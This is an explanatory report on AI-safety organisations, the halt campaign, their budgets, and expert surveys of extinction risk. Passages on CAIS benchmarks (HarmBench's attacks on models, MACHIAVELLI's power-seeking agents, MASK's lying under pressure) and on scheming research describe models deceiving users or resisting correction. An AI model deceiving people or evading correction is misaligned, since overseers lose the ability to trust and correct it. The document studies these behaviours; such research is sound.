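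Inspectors could check a random sample of the records. If an operator falsifies a share *p* of its records and an inspector checks *k* records at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give about a 96 percent chance, however many records there are in total. Cankaya estimates that doing this many checks daily would take about three server processors. Ten times as many checks, on much longer texts, would take about 275. Both figures probably need to be at least ten times higher, because imitating the chips' rounding adds work.

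The largest gap for verifying a halt is that Cankaya tested only running models, not training them. Training software is more likely to use the unpredictable routines, although developers can replace those routines. The emulator also does not yet handle the mixture-of-experts design, which most leading models use. Finally, checking declared records cannot reveal undeclared chips.

MIRI's policy goal explains why Cankaya studied this problem, but it could have had little influence on the result, which depends on whether the numbers match. Cankaya also published the code. Someone who opposes a halt could use the same method to check which model a company is really running for its customers. The award suggests that other specialists valued the work, though the work competed only with papers on a similar theme. In *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, Soder and Wei say the workshop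 is for tools that support effective governance of AI.

### The budget

MIRI's total spending has changed much less than what it spends the money on. In its December 2025 fundraiser, MIRI (2025) expected its spending for that year to be about $7.1 million. It had spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024. Its median projection for 2026 was about $8 million, with $2.6 million for operations, $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research. The table compares this projection with audited spending from MIRI's *Independent Auditor’s Report for 2023* (2024) and *Independent Auditors’ Report for 2025*.

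| Year | Total | Research | Outreach | Research as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $5.36M | $3.58M | $0.19M | 67% |
| 2023 | $7.10M | $5.10M | $0.95M | 72% |
| 2024 | $6.48M | $3.25M | $1.76M | 50% |
| 2025 | $7.66M | $1.76M | $3.80M | 23% |
| 2026 (projected) | $8.1M | $2.3M | $3.2M | 28% |

The shares are not perfectly comparable from year to year because MIRI charged about $220,000 of rent to research in 2023 and almost none in 2025. Salaries alone show much the same change, with research falling from about 80 percent of MIRI's salaries in 2023 to 33 percent in 2025.

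The year 2025 was also unusual because MIRI was promoting Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI spent about $350,000 on advertising that year, up from $250 the year before. For 2026, it projected that outreach would fall somewhat and research would recover to 28 percent, so it was not planning to phase research out.

Alignment research is only a small part of that 28 percent, because MIRI counts most of its governance work as research. It says it supports "a small amount" of alignment work in-house but gives no figure. MIRI's accounts show that at the end of 2025 it held about $193,000 that donors had reserved for an "Eisenstat Research Program." This money may be for alignment work, but the accounts do not describe what the program studies.

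MIRI has much more money now than when it made the projection. Its fundraiser brought in $3.4 million of a $6 million goal, but two later gifts added $12.9 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). The institute says the donations have roughly tripled its reserves and will let it hire with more confidence. It has since expanded both its communications and its research. It launched AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service, and its governance team started a research fellowship and had published several of the resulting projects by September 2026. Outsiders can't yet tell which has grown faster, because the 2026 audit is scheduled for late 2027, according to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*.

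A former manager of MIRI's communications team moved in the opposite direction, leaving on good terms around the start of 2026 to do alignment research full time. The former manager said that MIRI had never stopped doing alignment research and still needs it because MIRI does not want to halt AI forever, but declined to say how many people there do it. The move shows that someone can return to technical work after years of campaigning. It is weaker evidence about MIRI, because the former manager, like the Agent Foundations team, now does that work elsewhere.

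### Can this research find against a halt?

A research team that is already committed to a policy can still do honest work, and may well find flaws in that policy, but it is less likely to recommend a different one.

MIRI's team has found at least one serious weakness in its own draft treaty. The treaty required owners to register large clusters of chips but exempted small ones, so that ordinary people would not break the rules by accident. Robi Rahman, a researcher on the team, simulated a developer spreading its training over many small sites and found that this could produce frontier-level models while every site stayed under the reporting limit. MIRI wrote that the extra cost would be unattractive but would not stop a developer with a strong enough motive.

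MIRI published this result even though it was inconvenient for a halt that depends on counting chips. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a member of the team admitted that the treaty had not dealt with the threat sufficiently, and announced a stricter definition of the clusters that owners must register. The post says the change "closes" the loophole, but estimates that it nearly doubles the cost of evasion and forces an evader to use five times as many sites, which makes cheating harder but not impossible. The rest of the protection comes from whistleblowers, inspections and an early effort to locate existing chips. The team concluded that an evader would be very unlikely to keep such an operation secret, and continued to recommend the halt.

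Other findings could support either side. In December 2025 MIRI posted an analysis suggesting that developers may learn to match older models with less computing power much faster than many people expected. If so, a fixed limit on training would become ineffective sooner. The workshop paper on how governments could lose control of AI makes a similar point about cheaper hardware and better algorithms. MIRI treats these trends as reasons to act quickly. A skeptic could conclude from the same evidence that a halt would not hold for long, and that the money should go to alignment or to defenses against misuse.

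The agenda includes questions whose answers could undermine the case for a halt. For instance, Barnett and Scher ask how viable it is to govern AI by controlling computing power. But the team's published work leans toward defending the proposal. In November 2025, the team published posts answering common objections to the treaty, such as secret projects and countries that refuse to join. No title or summary on the team's blog through September 2026 states a conclusion against a halt.

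MIRI has also presented a judgment as though it were a finding. Barnett and Scher wrote that "in our view" every scenario except a halt seemed to carry an unacceptable risk. A year later, MIRI left out that qualification when it told newsletter readers that a halt was the only scenario in the paper without such a risk. Someone who read only the newsletter could easily think the researchers had reached this conclusion by comparing the four scenarios, when they had mostly explained a view they already held.

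In 2020, MIRI's leaders publicly gave up on their main research program, which is some evidence that the institute could change its mind. Giving up on a halt would be harder, because they have since told the public and members of Congress that a halt is necessary, and the researchers who would have to report bad news about it now help to make that case. MIRI says its chief executive, its president and the governance researchers have done most of its work with policymakers and national security officials. Aaron Scher, for example, co-wrote the agenda and the treaty and studied how to verify research restrictions. He also wrote a 2026 statement that MIRI's leaders endorsed on the institute's behalf.

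Outsiders can read the governance work, which is an advantage over much of the older research. One reader of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* understood that the institute had withheld most of its past work for fear that it might be dangerous, and asked for a list of what MIRI had produced and what it had cost. The governance team publishes its treaty text, assumptions and, in Cankaya's case, code, so people who oppose a halt can look for problems that the team has less reason to find.

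## Conjecture and the Center for AI Safety: two other ways of combining research and campaigning

MIRI does its research and campaigning in one organization. At Conjecture, two of the three founders instead shifted to working with ControlAI, a separate campaign group, and in March 2026 Connor Leahy announced that Conjecture was shutting down. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) does research and campaigning at the same time, and kept publishing widely used research after it began to campaign. Conjecture's published output fell for several reasons at about the same time, which weakens its contrast with CAIS as evidence of how campaigning affects research.

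### Conjecture's research

Leahy first became known for making powerful AI more widely available. In July 2020 he founded EleutherAI, an open research group, with Sid Black and Leo Gao. They tried to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 and released some of the earliest large language models that anyone could download, partly so more people could do safety research on them.

Leahy, Black and Gabriel Alfour then started Conjecture as a for-profit company. *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, its April 2022 announcement, names investors including Nat Friedman, Patrick and John Collison, Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried. Conjecture raised roughly $10 million that year and grew from four employees to at least 22.

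Much of its early work was in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because a network seems to store more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in several. In December 2022 Lee Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture tested a simple remedy. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild a pattern of activity *x* from a list of candidate features *f*. In outline, it minimizes

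‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ|*f*ᵢ|

where *x̂* is the rebuilt pattern and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term penalizes errors and the second penalizes using many features at once, so the network learns to explain each pattern with only a few. On artificial data whose true features the researchers already knew, the method recovered them. Sparse autoencoders later became a standard tool in interpretability, including at Anthropic.

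By then Conjecture was changing direction. In February 2023 it announced a new agenda, Cognitive Emulation, which aimed to build AI systems whose limits people could predict. It considered this much easier than fully aligning a human-level AI. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* contrasts this agenda with the usual approach of training one very powerful general model and building agents on top of it. Conjecture would assemble a system from parts trained for specific tasks and use language models sparingly. It kept many of the details secret under an internal policy on dangerous information, so outsiders could not judge how feasible the plan was.

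Many of the interpretability researchers left after the change, including Sharkey, who went on to co-found Apollo Research. Leahy argued in a talk at MIT in March 2023 that interpretability would probably do more harm than good by default. As at MIRI, a leader lost confidence in a line of research before campaigning became the main job.

### The 2023 critique

In a long post on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2023, anonymous critics attacked Conjecture's research and conduct. They thought all of its public research, taken together, would not meet the standard of a workshop paper. They wrote that its posts often left assumptions unstated, relied on selected evidence and expressed more confidence than the results supported. They also thought the company had hired too fast, before it had a promising research direction.

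The critics also objected to Leahy's conduct. They cited his 2019 claim, made as a student, that he had replicated OpenAI's GPT-2, a claim he later corrected publicly after finding errors in his measurements. They also alleged that Conjecture had told investors and officials different things about itself and had exaggerated its standing in the field. They warned that its outreach might strike officials as alarmist and make them take extinction risk less seriously. The critics based their claims about what Conjecture told investors and officials on confidential complaints and gave no details, so readers could not check the claims and Conjecture could not answer them point by point.

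Conjecture called the document a "hit piece" but agreed that its research output had been weak, as it had said in a retrospective the previous November. It accused the critics of relying mostly on confidential funding discussions. The critics denied this and said over 90 percent of the piece came from public information and their own impressions. Conjecture also suspected that a disagreement about strategy had motivated the attacks on its reputation. It had criticized other people in the field for supporting OpenAI and Anthropic, and argued that anyone who really wanted to slow the AI race should push for a ban on superintelligence.

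Readers were divided too. The critique has a net score of only 12 from 121 votes on LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)*, a list of posts about the company. One commenter on the original said that Conjecture had labeled most of its posts as preliminary, and that a group looking for a rare breakthrough should expect many failures. Another asked how funders could judge such a group without looking at its results.

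The criticism of Conjecture's research was partly fair, since even Conjecture thought the output was weak. But critics who looked for finished papers gave too little credit to its work on sparse autoencoders, published as an interim report, which proved more useful than many finished papers.

### From the company to the campaign

Leahy campaigned while running Conjecture, where he was chief executive until 2026. He signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause in March 2023, spoke about extinction risk at the House of Lords in September, and was working with ControlAI by that autumn.

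The company's own publications changed over the same period. In October 2023 Conjecture proposed that only one international institution be allowed to develop advanced AI, with a global moratorium for everyone else. Its last known substantial research document, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024), appeared in December 2024. In it, Leahy and Alfour laid out a program for 2025 and beyond and warned that the current path of AI could undermine cybersecurity and lead to disaster. By August 2025 the company was promoting a product it called the foundation of Cognitive Emulation. Conjecture's *Tactics* advertised a way to build automated workflows in which a person could review every step, and invited new partners.

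In a March 2026 retrospective, Leahy wrote that Conjecture was drawing to a close and that he was joining ControlAI, which he had previously advised. He is now ControlAI's US Executive Director and focuses on policy, according to his staff biography, *Connor Leahy*. Miotti, ControlAI's founder and chief executive, says Leahy works from Washington.

Conjecture and ControlAI had shared people for years. Andrea Miotti announced Conjecture's standing offer to hold public debates in June 2023. In October 2024 Leahy, Alfour and Miotti wrote *The Compendium* with Chris Scammell and Adam Shimi, who had run Conjecture's incubator for new alignment researchers. *The Compendium* argues at length that superintelligence is dangerous. Alfour once posted research for Conjecture and now posts for ControlAI.

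It is much less clear whether Conjecture and ControlAI shared money or offices. Both started in London, but Conjecture was a company with venture investors and ControlAI is a nonprofit. Having people in common does not mean that Conjecture's investors paid for ControlAI's campaign. The two organizations' accounts and leases would be better evidence.

Moving to ControlAI also meant setting aside alignment as a goal, at least for now. Two people who started a company to speed up alignment research now work on a campaign that could succeed without such research. MIRI wants a halt so that people can eventually solve alignment. Miotti regards a global ban as necessary before anyone tries to build superintelligence safely, but says it is unclear whether ControlAI would later look for a way to do that.

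### What ControlAI counts

ControlAI thinks the main obstacle to a ban on superintelligence is that few politicians have heard the case for one. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour report that ControlAI's staff have met lawmakers more than 300 times, and that no one had ever explained extinction risk to most of these lawmakers before. Miotti and his colleagues blame this on experts who worry in private but speak cautiously in public.

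Their method imitates a sales funnel, in which a company tracks how many people pass from one stage to the next. Staff brief lawmakers, ask them to sign a campaign statement, and later count public remarks about extinction risk or superintelligence. Miotti and colleagues say that even a new graduate can work on raising one of these numbers.

In Britain, besides the 110 signatures on the statement, they reported 21 public declarations by lawmakers and two debates in the House of Lords. The group's only employee in Canada, who had no previous policy experience, briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. ControlAI reports more than 100 US briefings, a total that includes both members of Congress and staff. In the five months before Miotti and colleagues published their plan in April 2026, the group had about one employee on this work, met 18 members of Congress in person and briefed more than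 90 congressional offices.

These numbers are good evidence that a small group can get meetings, but weaker evidence of what the meetings achieved. ControlAI counts a lawmaker's declaration only if it came after a briefing, but the lawmaker might have made it anyway, especially in a year when AI was constantly in the news. Signing is also much easier for a lawmaker than voting for a law that would hold back domestic companies.

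Miotti and colleagues name eight witnesses at the Canadian hearings, of whom three came from ControlAI, two from the Future of Life Institute and one from MIRI. A legislator who counts these six as independent experts would overestimate how widely the field agrees on a ban, though all six may be right and parliament presumably heard from others.

The plan's forecasts are less well supported than its counts. Miotti and colleagues estimate about a 10 percent chance of achieving an international ban with $50 million a year, and about 30 percent with $500 million. In *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a discussion on LessWrong, a reader complained that the only support for the headline figure was a footnote attributing the probabilities mostly to "gut feeling." Another replied that people on the forum give such estimates all the time. That is true, but a donor deciding whether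 to give $50 million could reasonably want stronger support for the estimate.

A forum commenter also accused ControlAI's leaders of consistent deception and of strategically conflating extinction risk with other issues. Miotti replied with a list of public statements about extinction going back to 2023 and asked for specific examples of wrongdoing. The list is good evidence against the claim that the group hides its main concern, but it does not show whether every campaign made that concern equally clear. Leahy once argued in *TIME* for regulating deepfakes as a first step toward preventing extinction, whereas ControlAI now says it works only on extinction risk.

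In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the first US bill to ban superintelligence, and Leahy welcomed it on LessWrong the same day. ControlAI describes itself as strictly nonpartisan, but Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) presented the bill as a project of leading progressives. If Republicans come to see a ban as a progressive cause, careful briefings for both parties may not be enough to persuade them.

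### Research and public work side by side at CAIS

ControlAI's briefings depend partly on the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that CAIS published in May 2023. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did hundreds of researchers and public figures, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Miotti and colleagues say the statement has greatly helped their work, and that no one has since got the heads of the leading companies to sign anything as candid.

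The statement could attract such a broad group because it called extinction risk a global priority without proposing any law, deadline or limit on companies. The heads of the same three companies had not signed the Future of Life Institute's letter two months earlier, which asked them to stop training their most powerful models for six months.

CAIS asked for something much more specific in 2024, when its Action Fund, a legally separate organization, co-sponsored California's SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than $100 million and 10^26 operations to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. After winning amendments, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom vetoed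 it, saying it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were.

CAIS also supports outside research by running a computing cluster that safety researchers can use for free. Few university groups could otherwise afford enough chips to experiment on large models. Much of the resulting work is published under the names of universities.

Its own research focuses on methods for testing and controlling models. MACHIAVELLI, released in April 2023, placed AI agents in text-based adventure games and measured how often they sought power or harmed others to win. That October, Representation Engineering showed ways to read and adjust concepts such as honesty inside a model. Both were collaborations with university researchers.

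CAIS and its collaborators released two major benchmarks while SB 1047 was before the legislature. HarmBench gave researchers a common way to compare attacks that get a model to produce harmful material. WMDP used multiple-choice questions to test models for knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and came with a method for removing it. *Safetywashing*, a paper from July 2024, found that scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable in general, which was awkward for anyone who designs such tests, including CAIS. The finding meant that a company could present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety.

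AI companies kept using CAIS's benchmarks after the fight over SB 1047. In January 2025, CAIS and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from specialists in many fields. The organizers first tried each question on leading models and kept those the models got wrong. OpenAI and Google had both opposed the bill, but within weeks of the release OpenAI reported a score of 26.6 percent for its research agent, and in March Google reported 18.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI later published results on MASK, a CAIS benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, though CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI.

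This is fairly strong evidence that lobbying did not make CAIS's technical work unusable to the companies it wanted to regulate, but weaker evidence that those companies trusted CAIS. Anyone can run a public benchmark without giving the benchmark's makers access to anything, and a company has commercial reasons to report a score that its rivals report. CAIS's later statement calling Anthropic unsafe, in November 2026, is a harder test of such relationships than a state bill.

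### Comparing the output

As of May 2025, Conjecture's *Latest Articles* listed at least 20 articles from 2022, 15 from 2023 and two from 2024, which gives a rough count of what the company published. Two of the dates appear to be wrong. The LessWrong list places a discussion between Alfour and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in February 2023 rather than 2024, and an essay on research methods in July 2022 rather than 2023. The table uses the LessWrong dates. For CAIS, the table names prominent releases rather than giving a total, so it can show that major work continued but not whether the number of papers rose or fell.

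| Year | Articles on Conjecture's list | Prominent CAIS research | CAIS's public work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | at least 21 | | |
| 2023 | 15 | MACHIAVELLI, Representation Engineering | Statement on extinction risk |
| 2024 | 1 | HarmBench, WMDP, *Safetywashing* | SB 1047 |
| 2025 | none by May | Humanity's Last Exam, MASK | |

Conjecture's output fell suddenly after February 2023, which the annual figures don't show. Ten of the 15 articles from that year appeared in January and February, and the last of those ten announced Cognitive Emulation. Of the five published in the rest of the year, two were technical, two were about policy, and one was a survey of the staff's expectations about AI. The only article from 2024 marked the company's second anniversary.

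Campaigning may have contributed to the drop in articles, since Leahy was spending more time with journalists and officials. But the drop began before his work with ControlAI became prominent that autumn, and it came just as the company adopted a more secretive agenda and lost many of its interpretability researchers. Conjecture was also developing products and had failed to raise as much money as it wanted for expansion. Any of these could have reduced the number of articles without any campaigning.

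The count is also a poor measure of research. On Conjecture's list, a short essay on cognitive biases counts as much as the report on sparse autoencoders. The list includes policy proposals but omits some technical work, such as a May 2023 note by Sharkey on making part of a network easier to analyze. It also omits the 2024 roadmap, even though Conjecture published it on its own website. Any work the company kept secret is missing too.

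CAIS is an imperfect comparison for other reasons. Many of its co-authors came from partner universities and companies, so a paper could go ahead while CAIS's own staff were busy elsewhere. It also started campaigning within about a year of its founding, which leaves very little earlier output for comparison. The Action Fund could lobby for SB 1047 without taking CAIS's researchers off their projects, whereas Conjecture's chief executive was also its best-known campaigner.

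## How a campaign can affect what a study asks and reports

A policy goal can shape a study, mostly through the choice of question and the wording of the headline, even when everyone involved reports the data honestly. Two surveys of AI researchers show how large the effect can be. In one, the median researcher gave at least a 5 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparable. In the other, about 3 percent named that kind of disaster as their main worry. Both results could be true of the same people, but someone who wants to slow AI down can quote the first, while someone who thinks the fear is overblown can quote the second.

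### Where a policy goal can enter

A research group that chooses one-sided questions can't make up for it by studying them carefully. MIRI's governance team wants a halt, so it mostly studies how to enforce one. Each of its papers can be sound even if the collection leans one way. To notice this, a reader has to look at everything the group has studied and ask whether any of the possible answers would have been unwelcome to the group.

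A study's design covers whom or what the researchers study, the exact wording or test conditions, and how they sort the results. The criteria in FLI's safety index, for instance, partly determine which companies fail. A good way to check the design is to change a detail that shouldn't matter and see whether the result changes. Outsiders can do this if the researchers publish their full materials.

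Researchers also decide when to stop testing. Someone looking for a dangerous behavior can keep running a model until the behavior appears. A behavior that occurs at random in one run out of 100 has about a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in 300 runs. A report that the model showed the behavior would be true, but readers would also need to know the number of runs. A plan published in advance, or a log of every run, would provide it.

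Far more people see a study's headline than its methods, and the simplest check is to compare the headline with the exact question the researchers asked. MIRI's newsletter fails this check where it leaves the words "in our view" out of a judgment about a halt. Where a study is published determines who examines it before it becomes news. The useful evidence is when the press reported the result, when outside reviewers saw it, and what the researchers changed in between.

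### What AI Impacts asked

AI Impacts is a small research project that Katja Grace leads and MIRI has fiscally sponsored. It has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the 2023 survey, Grace's team wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in six leading conferences and journals, about 20,000 people. It paid respondents $50 and sent many reminders. About 15 percent of those contacted, or 2,778 people, answered at least one question.

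AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists three wordings of the extinction question, which the survey software assigned at random. Respondents given the first wording estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The second wording limited the same outcome to within 100 years, and the third covered only cases where people cannot control advanced AI. The median answer was 5 percent for the first two and 10 percent for the third. The mean for the first wording, among 1,321 people, was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high probabilities.

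The 10 percent figure is odd because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. The software assigned the wordings at random, so the groups should have held similar views. The difference suggests that many people answered from a general impression rather than a worked-out estimate.

AI Impacts ran its next survey, of 1,580 researchers, in 2024 and published the results in September 2026 under a title that described AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought." Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that more than half gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, and 72 percent wanted more priority for AI safety research. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that 38 to 51 percent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome that bad, so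 the increase may be small.

### What University College London asked

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) emailed 99,516 people in June 2024, picked at random from those who had written recent AI papers on a public preprint server. The team offered no payment. Among many other questions, it asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" It received 3,718 answers to that question and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

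Malicious use was the largest category at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and jobs (7.1 percent). Alignment and control had 4.0 percent, and existential risk had 3.4 percent. On a separate question, 87 percent of respondents thought AI's benefits equaled or outweighed its risks.

| | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | about 20,000 | 99,516 |
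| People in the results | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Payment | $50 | none |
| Question | probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | the one thing about AI that worries you most |
| Result | median of 5 or 10 percent | 3.4 percent named existential risk |

Suppose a researcher puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent but thinks mass unemployment is almost certain. AI Impacts would count this person among those who see a serious risk of extinction, while UCL would count them among those concerned about jobs. AI Impacts' result is good evidence that many AI researchers are unwilling to rule out catastrophe, but not that they worry about it most or that the true probability is 5 percent. UCL's result is good evidence about which concerns come to mind first, but it doesn't measure how likely anyone thinks extinction is.

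Both results have produced headlines that go too far. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the median of widely scattered guesses as a joint finding and left out disempowerment. Grace concedes that many respondents may have had something other than literal extinction in mind. On the other side, Karanam, the UCL researcher who did most of the sorting, titled an article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered, "Our survey suggests not." The article does add that the 3 percent figure leaves out a larger group who worried about control or alignment.

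The UCL team's grouping of categories also affects the figures readers see. The team combined four kinds of worry about how people use AI into a cluster of nearly 25 percent, but gave no combined total for existential risk, alignment and control, and disempowerment. That total would be at most 8.4 percent, about the same as misinformation, and would include some people with more ordinary concerns, such as relying on a poorly aligned system for important decisions. Still, combining the three would change the figure available for a headline from "3 percent" to "up to 8 percent."

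Both teams came to the subject with commitments. Besides its tie to MIRI, AI Impacts has received money from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. O'Donovan and colleagues study science and technology as social institutions and want the public to have more say over AI. They present their 3 percent figure as a correction to the AI safety field, and recommend that policymakers work on problems the public already worries about instead of speculating about future ones. Their conclusion supports one side of a policy argument as clearly as Grace's does, though they aren't running a campaign.

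### The criticisms of the surveys

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from a "doomer" perspective, and that some asked people to assume someone will build machines better than humans at every task. None of the three versions of the extinction question includes that assumption, so this objection affects other parts of the survey more than the headline result. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part, regretted it because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

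O'Donovan and colleagues complain more broadly that asking experts for probabilities hides their uncertainty and excludes other concerns. The second claim is mistaken, because AI Impacts also asked about misinformation, inequality and authoritarian control, and more than half of respondents thought each deserved substantial or extreme concern. AI Impacts could have written a headline very like UCL's from its own data.

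Most of the people AI Impacts invited to its survey never answered, and those who did may have been unusually worried. Grace argues that this had little effect on the results, because the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress and 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. The median answer was 5 percent. Even if the people who dropped out had been the least worried 5 percent, the true median would be near the 47th percentile of the answers she received, which is also 5 percent. Her best evidence is that people who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, and they are unlikely to have taken part to promote a cause.

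A link to MIRI might also have attracted people worried about AI. In 2022 Grace tried several logos on the invitations, including MIRI's, and saw no systematic difference in response rates. She does not call this a careful experiment, because she sent these invitations in small batches and changed other details as she went.

Recruitment can affect a survey's results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked people attending a talk at Harvard a slightly reworded version of Grace's question. Before the event, their median answer fell between 40 and 60 percent. The rewording may have contributed to the gap from Grace's result, but most of it probably comes from who chose to attend.

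Grace has criticized the UCL survey in turn. She puts its response rate at 4 percent, compared with 15 percent for her own survey, and notes that the team discarded a fifth of the completed surveys and reported no effort to measure bias. The comparison of rates is a little unfair, because her 15 percent includes everyone who answered anything, while her figure for UCL includes only people in the final analysis. UCL's rate was 7.6 percent if you count everyone who started. O'Donovan and colleagues say they kept only completed surveys from people who had ticked a consent form, and they admit that their respondents probably weren't representative.

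A harder problem for AI Impacts is that wording easily changes expert forecasts. In its 2023 survey, the median date for machines that can do every task and the median date for full automation of all jobs were more than 69 years apart, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out. In another group's experiment, people's estimates of the chance of extinction fell almost a millionfold when they first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X." Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who meant a tiny number would have written 0 or 1 percent, not 5.

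In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Shendruk (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that such numbers are hunches expressed as percentages. Grace largely agrees that they are unreliable as forecasts, but says they refute the old claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. Her defense is convincing, and it also means that campaigners should not cite 5 percent as if it were a measurement.

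Researchers can also ask experts to rate many risks on the same scale. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They expected the most severe harms to come from five sources, including dangerous AI capabilities and false information. This method avoids making people choose a single worry, but the results can be exaggerated in a different way. The experts gave 18 risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and a "catastrophe" could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion.

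None of these results shows what researchers want governments to do, which has to be asked directly. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development, but that figure combines support for two quite different policies.

### Chimpanzees and scheming AI

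In the 1970s several research teams taught signs to chimpanzees and reported that the animals were learning language. One chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water" and then "bird" near a swan. Washoe might have been inventing a name for the swan or simply naming the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied film of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of its signs copied the teacher's. He gave up his belief that Nim could form sentences.

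Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, compare that episode with research on AI scheming in their 2025 paper *Lessons from a Chimp*. They think scheming research also relies too heavily on anecdotes. A transcript of a model planning to deceive someone is memorable, but it records only one run, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

They also want more control conditions. Suppose a model deceives its users in 12 of 100 runs when its instructions conflict with what its developer wants, and in 11 of 100 runs when there is no conflict. The conflict then explains almost none of the deception. Without the second set of runs, a researcher might conclude that the model was protecting its goal, when it may have been confused or playing a role.

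Their third complaint is about language. Researchers who write that a model "wanted" to avoid correction are choosing one explanation of its behavior, often before ruling out others. It would be safer to describe the model's instructions, its output and how often that output appeared.

Summerfield and colleagues link these habits to the researchers' beliefs. In a passage quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, they write that people with a genuine concern about powerful AI may be "naturally prone to over-interpret" signs of rogue behavior. They add that most of the papers come from a small, close-knit group who expect superintelligence soon. They take the risk seriously, which is partly why they want better evidence.

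One reply is that a demonstration need only show that something *can* happen. If a company says that its model never deceives users, one clear case disproves the claim, even if the case is rare and the test artificial. Safety engineers also look for failures under unusual conditions. This reply answers the complaint about anecdotes well, as long as the researcher claims only that the behavior is possible. It answers the other two complaints less well, because a claim about why the model did something needs a comparison. An official who sees such a demonstration in a briefing about a ban could also easily conclude that the model usually behaves that way.

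Campaigning can't be the main cause of these faults. Apollo Research and Anthropic produced some of the best-known studies of scheming, and neither was campaigning for a halt. A shared belief that the danger is close could explain the faults just as well, and many people who never campaign hold that belief.

### Publishing outside peer review

AI safety has built its own system for training researchers and sharing results, largely apart from universities. Many researchers publish on preprint servers or on LessWrong. The more selective Alignment Forum admits authors who have earned the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough to get in. Transformer, a publication about AI whose main funder also pays for much AI safety research, describes this system as efficient but insular. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, once collected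 reasons that researchers outside academia give for avoiding the usual venues. They said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write papers for those venues, and they were too busy.

Speed is the best argument for this system. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, which Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo compares to three years in other fields. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of more than 18,000 academic papers, found that the models in newly published studies were falling further behind the best available ones. On an index of capability, the gap was almost three times as large in April 2026 as in April 2023. Slow publication is probably one reason. A reader who relied on these papers would tend to underestimate current AI, so waiting for review can also introduce bias.

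Peer review in computer science is also often poor. Reviewers are overworked and unpaid, and enough of them have had chatbots do their reviews that a leading conference has condemned the practice. Most machine-learning researchers now post papers before review, whether or not they work on safety.

The argument for outside checking is that people who share assumptions tend to miss the same mistakes. Language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore earlier academic work and keep rediscovering its methods. An outsider is more likely to notice the repetition and has less to lose by pointing it out. Outside review also affects the work's credibility with people who can't judge it themselves, since many of them trust science partly because of its slow procedures.

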